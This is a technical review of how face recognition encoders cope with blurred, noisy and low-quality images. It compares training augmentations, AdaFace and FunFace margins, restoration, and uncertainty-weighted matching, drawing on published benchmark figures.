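Across the seven classifiers in Hendrycks and Dietterich's main comparison, the correlation between clean error and mean corruption error is 0.93. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error falls from 43.5% to 23.9%, and mean corruption error falls from 100% to 76.7%. Yet VGG-19 has a lower clean error than ResNet-18 (27.6% against 30.2%) and a higher mean corruption error (88.9% against 84.7%).

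The better classifiers did not lose less accuracy when the pictures got worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure this loss by subtracting the clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

Performance on this measure hardly improved from AlexNet to ResNet, and may have declined slightly. The newer networks did better on corrupted pictures mostly because they were better at recognising objects in general.

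The link looks weaker for faces, with a correlation of 0.77 across Kang and colleagues' 19 encoders. Part of the difference may come from the encoders' narrow range of clean accuracy on LFW, which lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship is the same. The encoders' clean error rates span less than two points, compared with almost 20 for the classifiers.

The choice of training images can override the link between clean accuracy and accuracy under corruption. Yin and colleagues' noise training lowered an ImageNet classifier's clean accuracy by two points but raised its average accuracy under corruption from 50.9% to 57.4%. An operator who expects poor images should therefore test encoders on such images, even when one has higher clean accuracy.

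### Blurred images in training

Jang and Tong trained one copy of AlexNet to recognise 395 celebrities and another to classify images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Training for both began with heavily blurred greyscale pictures and ended with sharp ones. The Gaussian blur started at $\sigma=8$ pixels on 224-pixel images and fell to 4, 2, 1 and then 0. The starting blur is equivalent to $\sigma=4$ pixels on a 112-pixel crop. They trained control networks only on sharp pictures.

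After the second stage, the face network could already recognise sharp faces, although all its training pictures so far had been blurred. At the end of training it still recognised blurred ones. On photographs of ten well-known people, its accuracy was close to that of 20 human participants, and it did better than the control even under stronger blur than was used in its training. The object network almost immediately lost its ability to recognise blurred pictures. It correctly named 19.2% of pictures blurred with $\sigma=8$ after the first stage and 0.37% after the second (chance is 0.1%). The same pattern appeared with VGG-19, a larger network.

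To find the cause, Jang and Tong gave the object pictures the same average frequency spectrum as the faces, but the network still lost its tolerance of blur. Networks trained to distinguish 116 breeds of dog or 52 species of bird lost it too, so a need for fine distinctions can't be the whole explanation. Jang and Tong conclude that coarse patterns are enough to recognise faces at many levels of blur, while object recognition needs finer ones.

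The face task may also have been too easy. By the second stage, the face network made almost no mistakes on its training pictures, and Jang and Tong point out that it had little left to learn from sharper ones. The object network still had much to learn, and the further training overwrote what had worked for blurred pictures. An encoder that has to separate hundreds of thousands of people might behave more like the object network. The tests also used new photographs of people from the training set, so they don't show whether the face network tolerates blur in pictures of people it wasn't trained on.

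Other evidence on faces is mixed. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019) ran similar simulations of face recognition and found no advantage in starting with blurred images. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* later reviewed such work and cited two studies as suggesting potential benefits of starting with blur, "at least in the domain of face recognition".

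Object-recognition networks can learn to tolerate blur if blurred images are included throughout training. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* found that training on a mix of blurred and sharp images made networks better at recognising blurred objects. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, networks trained on such a mix also became more sensitive to shape and predicted the brain's responses to objects better than standard networks did.

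### Which findings hold for faces?

| Finding | Classifier evidence | Face evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training helps against noise but harms fog and contrast | On ImageNet, shot noise 42.9 → 68.2%, fog 57.2 → 47.4% | The large benchmarks don't compare encoders trained with and without noise | Untested in those benchmarks |
| Robustness to one corruption often fails to transfer | Training on one blur doesn't protect against others, but training on many corruptions helps | Training on 16-pixel faces harms comparison with sharp ones | A related failure occurs; transfer between noise and blur is untested |
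| New normalisation statistics recover accuracy | ResNet-50's corruption error falls from 76.7% to 62.2% | Large gains under noise and low contrast, little or none under seven other corruptions | Holds in part, with a refitted threshold |
| Better clean accuracy goes with better robustness | Correlation of 0.93 across seven networks | Correlation of 0.77 across 19 encoders | Holds, less strongly |
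| Training from blurred to sharp gives no lasting tolerance of blur | Object networks lose it at the next stage | One study found lasting tolerance for 395 known people, another found no advantage | Fails in one study; untested on strangers |

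## Which training methods make an encoder more robust?

Training on mildly degraded photographs makes an encoder somewhat better at recognising faces in poor images, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean ones. Further training on real surveillance footage can bring larger gains, but it can also more than double how often the encoder fails to match two better-quality photographs of the same person. An encoder that improves on artificially corrupted faces doesn't always improve on real poor-quality images.

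### Degrading the training photographs

The usual method is augmentation, in which software alters a random share of the training photographs and keeps their identity labels. In *AdaFace*, Kim, Jain and Liu (2022) used three alterations, each with a probability of 0.2. Cropping blackens everything outside a random rectangle; photometric jitter changes hue, saturation and brightness; and rescaling blurs the image by shrinking it and enlarging it again. If the software chooses each alteration independently, it changes about half of the images ($1-0.8^3=49\%$).

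*FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) adds noise, greyscale conversion, masked rectangles and geometric distortion, which raises the share to about 75%. Dilaver and Riggan use rescaling and photometric jitter with a probability of 0.2. For low-quality training images, they add a zoom and a second kind of shrinking and enlarging, each with a probability of 0.1. None of these recipes includes motion blur or JPEG compression, and only FunFace's includes noise.

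It is less clear how much to degrade the training photographs. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) trained a small encoder with 3.65 million parameters several times. In each run they shrank all the training photographs to one width, which differed between runs, and then enlarged them back to 112 pixels. They tested the encoders on pairs of faces in which one had been artificially shrunk, and on the natural low-resolution photographs of TinyFace. The TinyFace score is mean average precision, which is high when all gallery pictures of the right person rank near the top. The two TinyFace columns differ only in how the software aligned the faces.

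| Training photographs | Artificially shrunk faces, accuracy | TinyFace, learned aligner | TinyFace, padded crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 78.9 | 52.6 | 47.2 |
| Shrunk to 56 pixels | 80.3 | 54.7 | 49.3 |
| Shrunk to 28 pixels | 80.7 | 49.3 | 48.5 |

Training at 28 pixels gave the best result on artificially degraded images. On real photographs, it did worse than training without degradation when the learned aligner was used, but slightly better with padded crops, so the harm depends partly on alignment. The milder 56-pixel setting was best on TinyFace with both alignment methods. A 56-pixel image can hold patterns of up to 28 cycles per face width, roughly the range that affects match scores most, while a 28-pixel image can hold only up to 14.

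Training with more realistic image damage improved accuracy only slightly over training with mild shrinking. Luevano and colleagues also used a method from image restoration that applies random blur, resizing, noise and JPEG compression, usually repeats the first three, and ends with a 32-pixel image. The resulting encoder placed the right person among the first five candidates for 68.6% of TinyFace probes, compared with 68.2% for mild shrinking and 66.6% for ordinary training.

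Distillation trains a student network to reproduce, from a degraded photograph, the embedding that a trained teacher network computes from the sharp original. This raised accuracy on artificially shrunk faces to 82.2%, the highest in the study, but on TinyFace it did slightly worse than training on shrunk images alone.

Two other studies also found that artificial damage does not fully replace real damage in training. *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (2026) found that training with synthetic degradations gave the best accuracy of the methods compared, but the models still performed poorly on real surveillance images. *Restore What Matters* (2026) found that augmentation alone was not enough, and that adding real low-quality photographs to the training set improved accuracy significantly.

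### Training images that nobody could identify

Strong augmentation makes the person in some images unidentifiable. The loss still penalises the network for misclassifying these images, and the network can reduce this penalty only by using something other than the face. Kim and colleagues name clothing colour and image resolution as likely cues. The network could also use hair or background. An encoder that relies on such cues may match two strangers because they wear similar clothes.

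Kim and colleagues' augmentation experiment is consistent with these shortcuts, though it did not test for them directly. They compared AdaFace with CurricularFace, a loss that puts more weight on hard images as training proceeds. The clean score in the table is the average accuracy on five standard sets. The other score averages six identification rates on IJB-S, a set of surveillance videos of 202 people.

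| Probability of each alteration | Clean sets, CurricularFace | Clean sets, AdaFace | IJB-S, CurricularFace | IJB-S, AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.85 | 96.72 | 41.00 | 40.95 |
| 0.2 | 96.75 | 96.88 | 40.84 | 41.82 |
| 0.3 | 96.59 | 96.78 | 40.58 | 41.93 |

Without augmentation, AdaFace has no advantage. With augmentation, AdaFace improves on surveillance video, while CurricularFace gets slightly worse on both kinds of image. The differences are at most about one point, and Kim and colleagues report no repeated runs.

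### How AdaFace adapts the margin to quality

AdaFace uses the feature norm, the length of the embedding before scaling, as a stand-in for image quality. On 1,534 training images, the norm had a correlation of 0.52 with a quality score based on BRISQUE, an algorithm that rates how natural and undistorted a picture looks. This means the norm accounts for about 27% of the variation in that score. AdaFace needs no extra network to estimate quality, and it takes only about 1% longer to train than ArcFace.

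Typical norms differ between networks and change during training, so AdaFace compares each norm $\|z\|$ with the running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the norms in recent batches:

$$q=\operatorname{clip}\left(h\,\frac{\|z\|-\mu}{\sigma},\,-1,\,1\right),\qquad h=0.33$$

An image with an average norm has $q=0$. Only images with norms about three standard deviations from the mean reach $-1$ or $1$. Training treats $q$ as a constant when computing gradients, so the network can't reduce its loss simply by shortening embeddings.

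The value of $q$ then sets two margins. AdaFace replaces ArcFace's term for the correct person, $\cos(\theta_y+m)$, with

$$\cos(\theta_y+g_{\text{angle}})-g_{\text{add}},\qquad g_{\text{angle}}=-mq,\qquad g_{\text{add}}=m+mq$$

where $m=0.4$. ArcFace and CosFace are special cases. The last column of the table shows how close an embedding must come to its own class centre before its term exceeds that of a rival centre with a cosine of 0.2.

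| $q$ | Term for the correct person | Equivalent loss | Required angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (very short embedding) | $\cos(\theta_y+m)$ | ArcFace | 56° |
| 0 (average) | $\cos\theta_y-m$ | CosFace | 53° |
| 1 (very long embedding) | $\cos(\theta_y-m)-2m$ | none | 23° |

The network therefore has to bring the embeddings of the best images much closer to the centre than those of the worst. But most images lie within one standard deviation of the mean, where the required angle varies only from about 50° to 55°.

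The angular margin also changes how strongly each image influences training. If $P$ is the probability that the network assigns to the right person, the expression for this weight in *AdaFace* simplifies to

$$s(1-P)\,\frac{\sin(\theta_y+g_{\text{angle}})}{\sin\theta_y}$$

For a clearly misclassified image, $P$ is close to zero and the fraction determines the weight:

| Angle to the correct centre | $q=-1$ | $q=0$ | $q=1$ |
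|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 75° | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 90° | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 105° | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Training gives the most weight to the hardest images among sharp ones, but the least weight to the hardest among poor ones, so that it concentrates on the poor images that the network can nearly recognise. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this can give too much weight to a sharp photograph labelled with the wrong name.

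AdaFace's formula gives unidentifiable images slightly less weight than easier poor-quality images, although Kim and colleagues describe the method as ignoring unidentifiable ones. The embedding of an unrecognisable face is roughly perpendicular to the person's centre, and at 90° the factor is 0.92 for both the shortest and the longest embeddings.

Kang and colleagues tested an AdaFace encoder and an ArcFace encoder with the same network structure. On corrupted LFW pairs, AdaFace was more accurate under low contrast (99.1% against 89.2%) and random occlusion (98.4% against 95.2%), which resemble the photometric jitter and cropping used in its training. It was also much more accurate under salt-and-pepper noise (87.1% against 74.5%), which doesn't resemble its training augmentations. Under Gaussian noise and defocus, the two were within two points, but AdaFace's separate results by severity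 are several points higher than its results in this comparison, so it's unclear whether AdaFace helps with those corruptions. The encoders may also have been trained on different photographs.

### FunFace and the limits of the feature norm

A picture can look good and still be of little use for recognition, for example because the head is turned away. Babnik and colleagues compared AdaFace's feature norms with three estimates of how useful each image is for recognition, using a version of LFW with large differences in quality. The norm rose with usefulness among the least useful images, but fell as usefulness increased among the more useful ones. It can therefore help pick out very poor images, but it doesn't rank the better ones correctly.

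Kim and colleagues validated the norm against BRISQUE, but when Babnik and colleagues discarded the images that BRISQUE rated lowest, the FNMR at a fixed FMR rose. Discarding images by CR-FIQA, a score designed for faces, lowered it. The norm's correlation of 0.52 with BRISQUE is therefore weak support for using the norm to measure recognisability. Even so, the norm worked better than BRISQUE inside the AdaFace loss, scoring 35.4 against 34.6 on IJB-S in a small experiment.

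FunFace adds a second measure to AdaFace's margins. The certainty ratio compares an image's similarity to the correct class centre with its similarity to the nearest wrong one:

$$\text{CR}=\frac{\cos\theta_y}{\max_{j\ne y}\cos\theta_j+\epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the method limits both cosines to values between 0 and 1. After normalising this ratio in the same way as the norm, FunFace replaces $q$ in both margins with

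$$\kappa=\lambda q+(1-\lambda)\,\widehat{\text{CR}}$$

The main results apparently use $\lambda = 0.1$, which gives the certainty ratio nine times the weight of the norm. Compared with AdaFace, the new term gives hard images less weight early in training and more weight later.

With WebFace4M, a set of 4.2 million training photographs, FunFace ranked the right person first for 73.3% of TinyFace probes, compared with 72.0% for the published AdaFace encoder. Most of this gain seems to come from FunFace's wider augmentations, because AdaFace reached 73.0% when Babnik and colleagues trained it with the same ones.

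The remaining 0.3 points may be chance. FunFace is identical to AdaFace at $\lambda=1$, so at $\lambda=0.9$ it should score almost the same as AdaFace, yet it scored 72.3%. Differences between training runs may therefore be larger than the gain from the certainty ratio.

FunFace's lead is bigger on surveillance images. On SurvFace, at an FMR of one in 100, it accepted 16.2% of genuine pairs, compared with 10.4% for the published AdaFace encoder. On drone footage filmed in passive surveillance, it identified 44.1% of faces, compared with AdaFace's 41.6%. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the loss from that of the augmentations either. FunFace also makes training slower, because it has to find the nearest wrong centre for every image. Babnik and colleagues measured an average time of 0.122 seconds with FunFace and 0.0075 seconds with AdaFace.

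### FaceMoE and further training on poor images

Another approach is to train an encoder on high-quality photographs and then fine-tune it on real low-quality ones. Ordinary fine-tuning can overwrite what the network has learned. In *FaceMoE*, Narayan and Patel (2026) try to limit this with a mixture of experts, a network that processes each input with only some of its parallel sub-networks.

FaceMoE is a transformer, so it divides the face into patches. In each block of the network, three experts replace a single sub-network. A small router computes a score for every expert and sends each patch $x$ to the two with the highest scores. The block then combines their outputs:

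$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{top 2}}w_i f_i(x),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j\in\text{top 2}}e^{r_j}}$$

Here $f_i$ is an expert and $r_i$ is its score. Two extra loss terms keep the scores small and spread the patches evenly over the experts. According to Narayan and Patel, one expert learns to handle mainly edges, hair and background, another smooth areas such as cheeks, and the third eyes, nose and other landmarks. The network has 2.17 times the capacity of the ordinary version and needs 1.66 times the computation.

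The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning and with PETALface, an earlier method that adds small quality-dependent modules to the network. BRIAR contains video taken at long range and from high vantage points. Its score is the percentage of genuine pairs accepted at an FMR of one in 1,000. The other scores are the percentage of probes whose best match is the right person. The models tested on BRIAR and IJB-S were fine-tuned on BRIAR's training images, so IJB-S also tests transfer to unfamiliar footage.

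| Encoder | BRIAR | IJB-S, video to video | TinyFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace, no fine-tuning | 45.9 | 22.5 | 72.7 |
| CosFace, ordinary fine-tuning | 29.7 | 16.4 | 71.3 |
| PETALface | 55.4 | 38.3 | 75.5 |
| FaceMoE | 61.5 | 44.8 | 76.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered all three scores, including those on the kind of images it trained on. But the experts explain only part of FaceMoE's advantage. Without the experts, the same training procedure reached 75.1% on TinyFace, almost four points more than ordinary fine-tuning. Assigning patches to experts at random gave 75.4%. Much of the benefit on TinyFace may therefore come from the fine-tuning schedule, which first trains only the last layer and then the whole network.

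Narayan and Patel also ran a stress test that matched artificially degraded probes against a clean gallery. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Damage to the probe | LFW | CFP-FF (frontal faces) | AgeDB-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.75 | 99.86 | 97.45 |
| Gaussian blur, $\sigma=1$ | 99.71 | 99.81 | 97.30 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 99.60 | 99.65 | 96.93 |
| Gaussian blur, $\sigma=5$ | 76.53 | 69.77 | 55.90 |

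Blur with $\sigma=1$ and JPEG compression at quality 30 are both mild. On a 112-pixel crop, the blur keeps 67% of the contrast at 16 cycles per face width, and the JPEG setting is gentler than the mildest one used by Kang and colleagues. Blur with $\sigma=5$ keeps only 8% of the contrast at 8 cycles per face width, and accuracy on AgeDB-30 falls close to chance.

Under the strong blur, the share of patches sent to one expert rose from 33.6% to 37.0%. Narayan and Patel interpret this as the router adapting, and attribute the remaining errors to identity information that can't be recovered. But they didn't test an ordinary encoder on the same images, so their results don't establish that routing helps against blur. Some of the identity information may also survive, since the face network that Jang and Tong trained on blurred pictures recognised familiar people at nearly the same level of blur.

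### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the most harmful small changes instead of random damage. At each step, the procedure searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$, and then adjusts the network's weights $w$ to reduce the loss on the altered image:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb E\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le b}L(x+\delta;w)\right]$$

PGD-AT trains the encoder on images with small perturbations chosen to cause errors. TRADES, a variant, trains on the clean image and adds a penalty if the output changes under the perturbation. Kang and colleagues tested ten defended face models on their corruptions. Some models used one of these two methods, and others altered the input, for example by random resizing and padding or by reducing the number of brightness levels. They report limited improvements.

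Adversarial training gave an object classifier smoother filters that blocked mild noise, so some benefit under noise would have been plausible. But the limit $b$ usually allows only changes that are hard to see. Strong noise and defocus alter the pixels far more, so the networks never train on damage of that size.

### Cleaning the training photographs

If unidentifiable images harm training, removing them might help. In *Different Defects, Different Effects*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) audited MS1MV3, a widely used set of 5.2 million face photographs. They deliberately kept severely blurred and covered faces as valid examples, so their results don't test this idea.

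They did look for other unsuitable images, and found that cartoons, paintings, statues and similar content made up 0.98% of the set, crops with black padding over the face 0.55%, and pictures with a second prominent face 0.24%. They then trained the same ArcFace encoder twice on each of several versions of the set. Removing only the cartoons and similar content barely changed average accuracy on five clean test sets (97.20% before, 97.23% after), but the encoder matched the original training's best result in about 22% fewer steps. Removing all three kinds of image brought no consistent benefit.

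Removing duplicates had a larger effect. Dias and colleagues removed 15.4% of the images as exact or near copies, which raised accuracy to 97.27% and cut the number of steps needed by about 24%. Removing the same number of images from each person at random did not help. None of these experiments used a test set made up only of poor-quality images.

### What the gains cost on clean photographs

Changing the loss or the augmentations has almost no effect on clean accuracy. In the table, the gain is the rise in the percentage of TinyFace probes matched to the right person. The clean score is the average accuracy on five standard sets, except in the last row, where it is the percentage of genuine pairs accepted on IJB-C at an FMR of one in 10,000.

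| Change | Gain on TinyFace, points | Better photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaFace instead of ArcFace | 0.9 | 97.46 → 97.51 |
| AdaFace with FunFace's augmentations instead of none | 2.0 | 97.55 → 97.54 |
| FunFace instead of AdaFace, same augmentations | 0.3 | 97.54 → 97.53 |
| FaceMoE, fine-tuned on TinyFace, instead of an ordinary transformer | 2.3 | 96.87 → 92.08 |

The first three rows use WebFace4M for training. The training set can matter more than the loss. When Kim and colleagues searched high-quality enrolment photographs for people in IJB-S videos, AdaFace identified 65.3% of them when trained on MS1MV2, an older set of 5.8 million photographs, and 70.4% when trained on WebFace4M. ArcFace trained on WebFace4M identified 69.3%.

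On better photographs, FaceMoE raised the share of genuine pairs missed from 3.1% to 7.9% on IJB-C and from 4.8% to 10.3% on IJB-B, although Narayan and Patel describe the loss as minimal. A version with a different transformer structure missed fewer, at 4.7% and 6.7% respectively. An operator who compares surveillance footage with good enrolment photographs might accept such a loss, but at a border gate with mostly clear pictures it would cause many needless rejections.

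## Should a degraded face be restored, given less weight or rejected?

When a system has several pictures of the same person, giving the poor ones less weight or leaving out the worst can lower its error rate considerably. Restoring a picture before recognition helps against noise, but when blur has destroyed detail, it helps little and sometimes makes recognition worse. Rejecting poor pictures lowers the error rate among the rest, but the system then fails to recognise the people in the rejected pictures.

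### Why restoration can change a face

A restoration network learns from pairs of clean and degraded photographs to estimate the clean picture $x$ from the degraded one $y$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate is

$$p(x\mid y)\propto p(y\mid x)\,p(x)$$

The factor $p(y\mid x)$ measures how well the candidate explains the degraded picture, and $p(x)$ measures how common such a face is among the training photographs. If blur has erased the shape of the eyelids, faces that differ only in their eyelids explain the picture equally well, so $p(x)$ alone determines the result. A network trained to minimise squared pixel error outputs roughly the average of these candidates. A generative network outputs a single sharp face, which may have another person's eyelids.

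Suppose eyebrow thickness has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 among the training faces, and a degraded picture shows it with an error variance of 3. The best estimate is then a quarter of the observed value. Two people with true values of +2 and −2 would be estimated, on average, at +0.5 and −0.5, so the difference between them shrinks from 4 to 1. *Restore What Matters* lists smoothness, facial symmetry and the usual positions of features among the assumptions that restoration networks learn from training faces.

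Published examples show such errors. *HDRFace* (2026), a paper on a generative restoration method, reports invented or over-sharpened fringes, eye corners, teeth and earrings in severely degraded pictures. In *Show and Polish* (2025), Han, Liu and colleagues show one video restorer whose output drifts towards a different person from frame to frame, and another that loses a subject's light blue irises. They chose these examples to show their own method's advantages, so the examples don't indicate how common the errors are.

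Turning a head towards the camera also requires a network to fill in what the picture doesn't show. In *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025), correcting lineup images with one method reduced an ArcFace encoder's accuracy from 89.5% to 80.4%, and another method reduced it to 43.4%, although the researchers thought the correction improved visual quality.

A restored picture can't contain more information about who was photographed than the degraded picture did, because the restoration network receives nothing else about that person. Restoration can still help by making the picture more like those the encoder was trained on. It should therefore help most when the corruption has left the identifying information intact and the encoder was trained on few degraded pictures.

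### What restoration does to accuracy

The tests by Kang and colleagues fit both expectations. They restored corrupted LFW pictures with a generative adversarial network (trained against a second network that separates real pictures from restored ones), a transformer, and a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps. Restoration raised accuracy under Gaussian noise and lowered it under defocus. Encoders with weak robustness benefited most. Kang and colleagues propose choosing a defence according to the corruption, which would first require a reliable way to identify it.

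*Restore What Matters* tests restoration on real long-range video from BRIAR, in which turbulent air blurs and warps the faces. The test set has 424 people to identify and 675 others as distractors. The researchers passed each video through a restoration network, then used an AdaFace encoder to compare the faces. The table gives the main results in per cent. A search is missed if it fails to identify an enrolled person when the threshold allows false alarms in 1% of searches for people who aren't enrolled.

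| Method | Genuine pairs accepted at an FMR of one in 1,000 | Right person among the first 20 | Missed searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restoration | 62.6 | 87.2 | 51.2 |
| Restore every video | 63.5 | 86.5 | 51.6 |
| Restore selected videos | 63.3 | 86.9 | 49.9 |
| Joint training | 64.1 | 87.4 | 49.9 |

Restoring every video improved verification slightly but made both kinds of search slightly worse. Most videos had little to gain, since the right person ranked first both before and after restoration for about 63.5% of an internal set of 1,689 videos. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to skip restoration when a video was already good enough or its rank was likely to get worse, which applied to about 70% of videos. They describe the 1,689 videos both as a test set and as training examples for this classifier, so its results may be overstated if the main comparison used some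 of the same videos.

Joint training adjusts the restoration network $R$ to suit the encoder. It minimises

$$L=L_{\text{recognition}}+\lambda\,\|R_0(y)-R(y)\|_1$$

where $L_{\text{recognition}}$ is the AdaFace loss on the restored faces, and $R_0$ is a frozen copy of the original restoration network. The second term keeps the output close to an ordinary restored picture, which makes it possible to train on real videos that have no clean version.

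Without that term, the root-mean-square pixel error on faces with simulated turbulence rose from 0.025 to 0.16. Yet the share of genuine pairs accepted in the BRIAR test barely differed from that with ordinary restoration (63.6% against 63.5%), and missed searches rose by only about one percentage point, to 52.5%. Pixel accuracy is evidently a very poor predictor of how well this encoder recognises faces.

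Several claims elsewhere in the paper don't match the table. The introduction gives the missed-search rate before joint training as 52.4% and mentions gains of over 3% on all measures, but the largest gain in the table is 1.5 points. The abstract reports a gain of 0.6 points in genuine pairs accepted at an FMR of one in 10,000, but in the table that is the gain of joint training over ordinary restoration at an FMR of one in 1,000. It is also unclear whether joint training was tested with the classifier that skips videos, so the last row may combine two improvements. None of the figures has a confidence interval, and a difference of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance.

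Restoration helped somewhat more on a subset of long-range videos with strong turbulence. The right person was among the first 20 candidates in 45.3% of searches without restoration and in 46.4% to 46.8% with it, depending on how the researchers trained the restoration network.

Better training of the encoder made a much larger difference than restoration. In a separate experiment, a vision transformer trained with ordinary augmentation placed the right person among the first 20 for 65.1% of probes, and restoration raised this to 67.2%. Adding real low-quality pictures to the training set alone raised it to 73.9%, and restoration then added only 0.6 points. An operator who can retrain the encoder on suitable pictures therefore has little to gain from restoration.

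### Matching embeddings with known uncertainty

An ordinary embedding doesn't indicate how reliable it is. Shi and Jain replace it with a Gaussian distribution that has a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension. The mean is the usual embedding, and the variance represents uncertainty about what the embedding would be if the picture showed the face perfectly.

To compare photographs $i$ and $j$, they calculate how likely it is that both have the same true value $z$. In one dimension this is

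$$\int \mathcal N(z;\mu_i,\sigma_i^2)\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)\,dz=\mathcal N(\mu_i-\mu_j;\,0,\,\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)$$

The right-hand side follows because the difference between two independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, and their variances add. Taking the logarithm and summing over all $D$ dimensions gives the mutual likelihood score:

$$s_{ij}=-\frac12\sum_{l=1}^{D}\left[\frac{(\mu_{i,l}-\mu_{j,l})^2}{\sigma_{i,l}^2+\sigma_{j,l}^2}+\log(\sigma_{i,l}^2+\sigma_{j,l}^2)\right]-\frac D2\log 2\pi$$

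The fraction gives less weight to differences between the means in uncertain dimensions. The logarithm lowers the score when either picture is uncertain, however similar the means are. If all variances are equal, the score ranks pairs in the same order as cosine similarity, since the squared distance between two vectors of length one is $2-2\cos\theta$.

For example, let every dimension have a variance of 0.001 for sharp pictures and 0.004 for blurred ones, with $D=512$. The cosines below come from the toy model of the unrecognisable cluster, where blur rotates an embedding by 60°. The scores omit the constant term.

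| Pair | Cosine similarity | Mutual likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, both sharp | 0.60 | 1,391 |
| Same person, one blurred | 0.30 | 1,216 |
| Strangers, both blurred | 0.75 | 1,205 |
| Strangers, one blurred | 0 | 1,156 |
| Strangers, both sharp | 0 | 1,091 |

Cosine similarity ranks the pair of blurred strangers first. The mutual likelihood score ranks them below both genuine pairs, but only narrowly below the second, so the method depends on accurate variances.

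Shi and Jain obtain the variances from a small extra network and leave the encoder unchanged. They train the extra network to maximise the scores of genuine pairs. A pair's score is highest when the summed variance in each dimension equals the squared difference between the means, so the network learns to predict how much photographs of the same person will disagree. When Shi and Jain repeated their degradation experiment with this score, heavy degradation still raised the scores of pairs showing different people, but those scores levelled off below most genuine scores.

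### Combining several frames

The same distributions show how to combine frames of one person. Multiplying the Gaussian densities adds their exponents:

$$-\frac12\sum_i\frac{(z-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}=-\frac12\left(z^2\sum_i\frac1{\sigma_i^2}-2z\sum_i\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}\right)+\text{const}$$

Completing the square gives another Gaussian, with

$$\frac1{\hat\sigma^2}=\sum_i\frac1{\sigma_i^2},\qquad \hat\mu=\hat\sigma^2\sum_i\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

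Each frame's weight is proportional to its precision, the inverse of its variance. Suppose that in one dimension a sharp frame has the value 0.06 with variance 0.001, and a blurred frame has −0.02 with variance 0.004. Their precisions are 1,000 and 250, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined value is 0.044, compared with 0.020 for a plain average, and the combined variance is 0.0008.

In the toy model, if blur has turned the second frame's embedding by 75° towards the cluster, a plain average has a similarity of 0.79 to the sharp frame, compared with 0.98 for the weighted average.

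The formula assumes that the frames' errors are independent, but neighbouring video frames often share the same blur, which averaging can't remove. Shi and Jain therefore use the smallest variance among the frames in each dimension instead of adding precisions.

On IJB-C, at an FMR of one in 100,000, precision weighting raised the share of genuine pairs accepted from 70.1% to 83.1%. Using the mutual likelihood score for matching as well raised it to 89.6%. At an FMR of one in 100, the two steps together added only 0.3 points. The encoder dates from 2019, and newer ones leave less room for improvement.

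Matching with uncertainty mainly helps systems that use a threshold. When Shi and Jain searched high-quality photographs for people in IJB-S surveillance videos, the right person ranked first in 50.0% of searches with ordinary embeddings and in 50.2% with both steps. With a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the share identified rose from 7.2% to 31.9%. A plausible reason is that the uncertainty of a blurred probe lowers its scores against all gallery entries by a similar amount, which hardly changes their order but prevents false alarms.

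### Distance from the unrecognisable cluster

A single number per picture can work nearly as well. Deng, Xiong and colleagues measure how far an embedding $f$ lies from $f_U$, the centre of the unrecognisable cluster:

$$e=1-f\cdot f_U$$

Both vectors have length one, and the score is capped at 1. If either picture in a pair scores below 0.60, the system returns "unsure". A face that scores exactly 0.60 has a similarity of 0.4 to the centre, so in the toy model the shared direction adds at most $0.4^2=0.16$ to the match score of two strangers whose pictures both pass.

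The researchers tested this rule on single pictures from IJB-C and counted every "unsure" as a non-match, so the rule gained nothing by skipping difficult pairs. At an FMR of one in 100,000, the share of genuine pairs wrongly rejected fell from 45.4% to 18.9%. As on TinyFace, blocking high-scoring pairs of unrecognisable strangers allowed a lower threshold. At an FMR of one in 1,000, where these pairs affect the threshold less, wrong rejections fell only from 7.1% to 6.7%.

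Deng, Xiong and colleagues weight each embedding in a set of pictures by $e^2$. The table shows the percentage of genuine pairs wrongly rejected at an FMR of one in 100,000.

| Encoder | Plain average | Weighted by $e^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 64 layers, CosFace loss | 12.6 | 9.3 |
| 101 layers, CosFace loss | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| 101 layers, ArcFace loss with several centres per person | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The reductions are 26%, 45% and 11%, while the abstract gives a single figure of 24%. The most accurate encoder benefits least.

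With the 101-layer CosFace encoder, averaging only the top-scoring 10% of pictures in each set raised wrong rejections to 20.3%, almost twice the rate for a plain average. Pictures of moderate quality evidently contain useful information, and averaging them cancels some of their errors.

Deng, Xiong and colleagues also tried removing the cluster's direction from each embedding:

$$v=f-(f\cdot f_U)\,f_U$$

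A plain average of these corrected embeddings, each scaled to length one, gave 6.4% wrong rejections, almost as few as weighting. In the toy model, this step would recover the person's direction perfectly as long as the face still had some identity signal. With real pictures, it would also amplify any random error left in a weak signal.

### TransFIRA+

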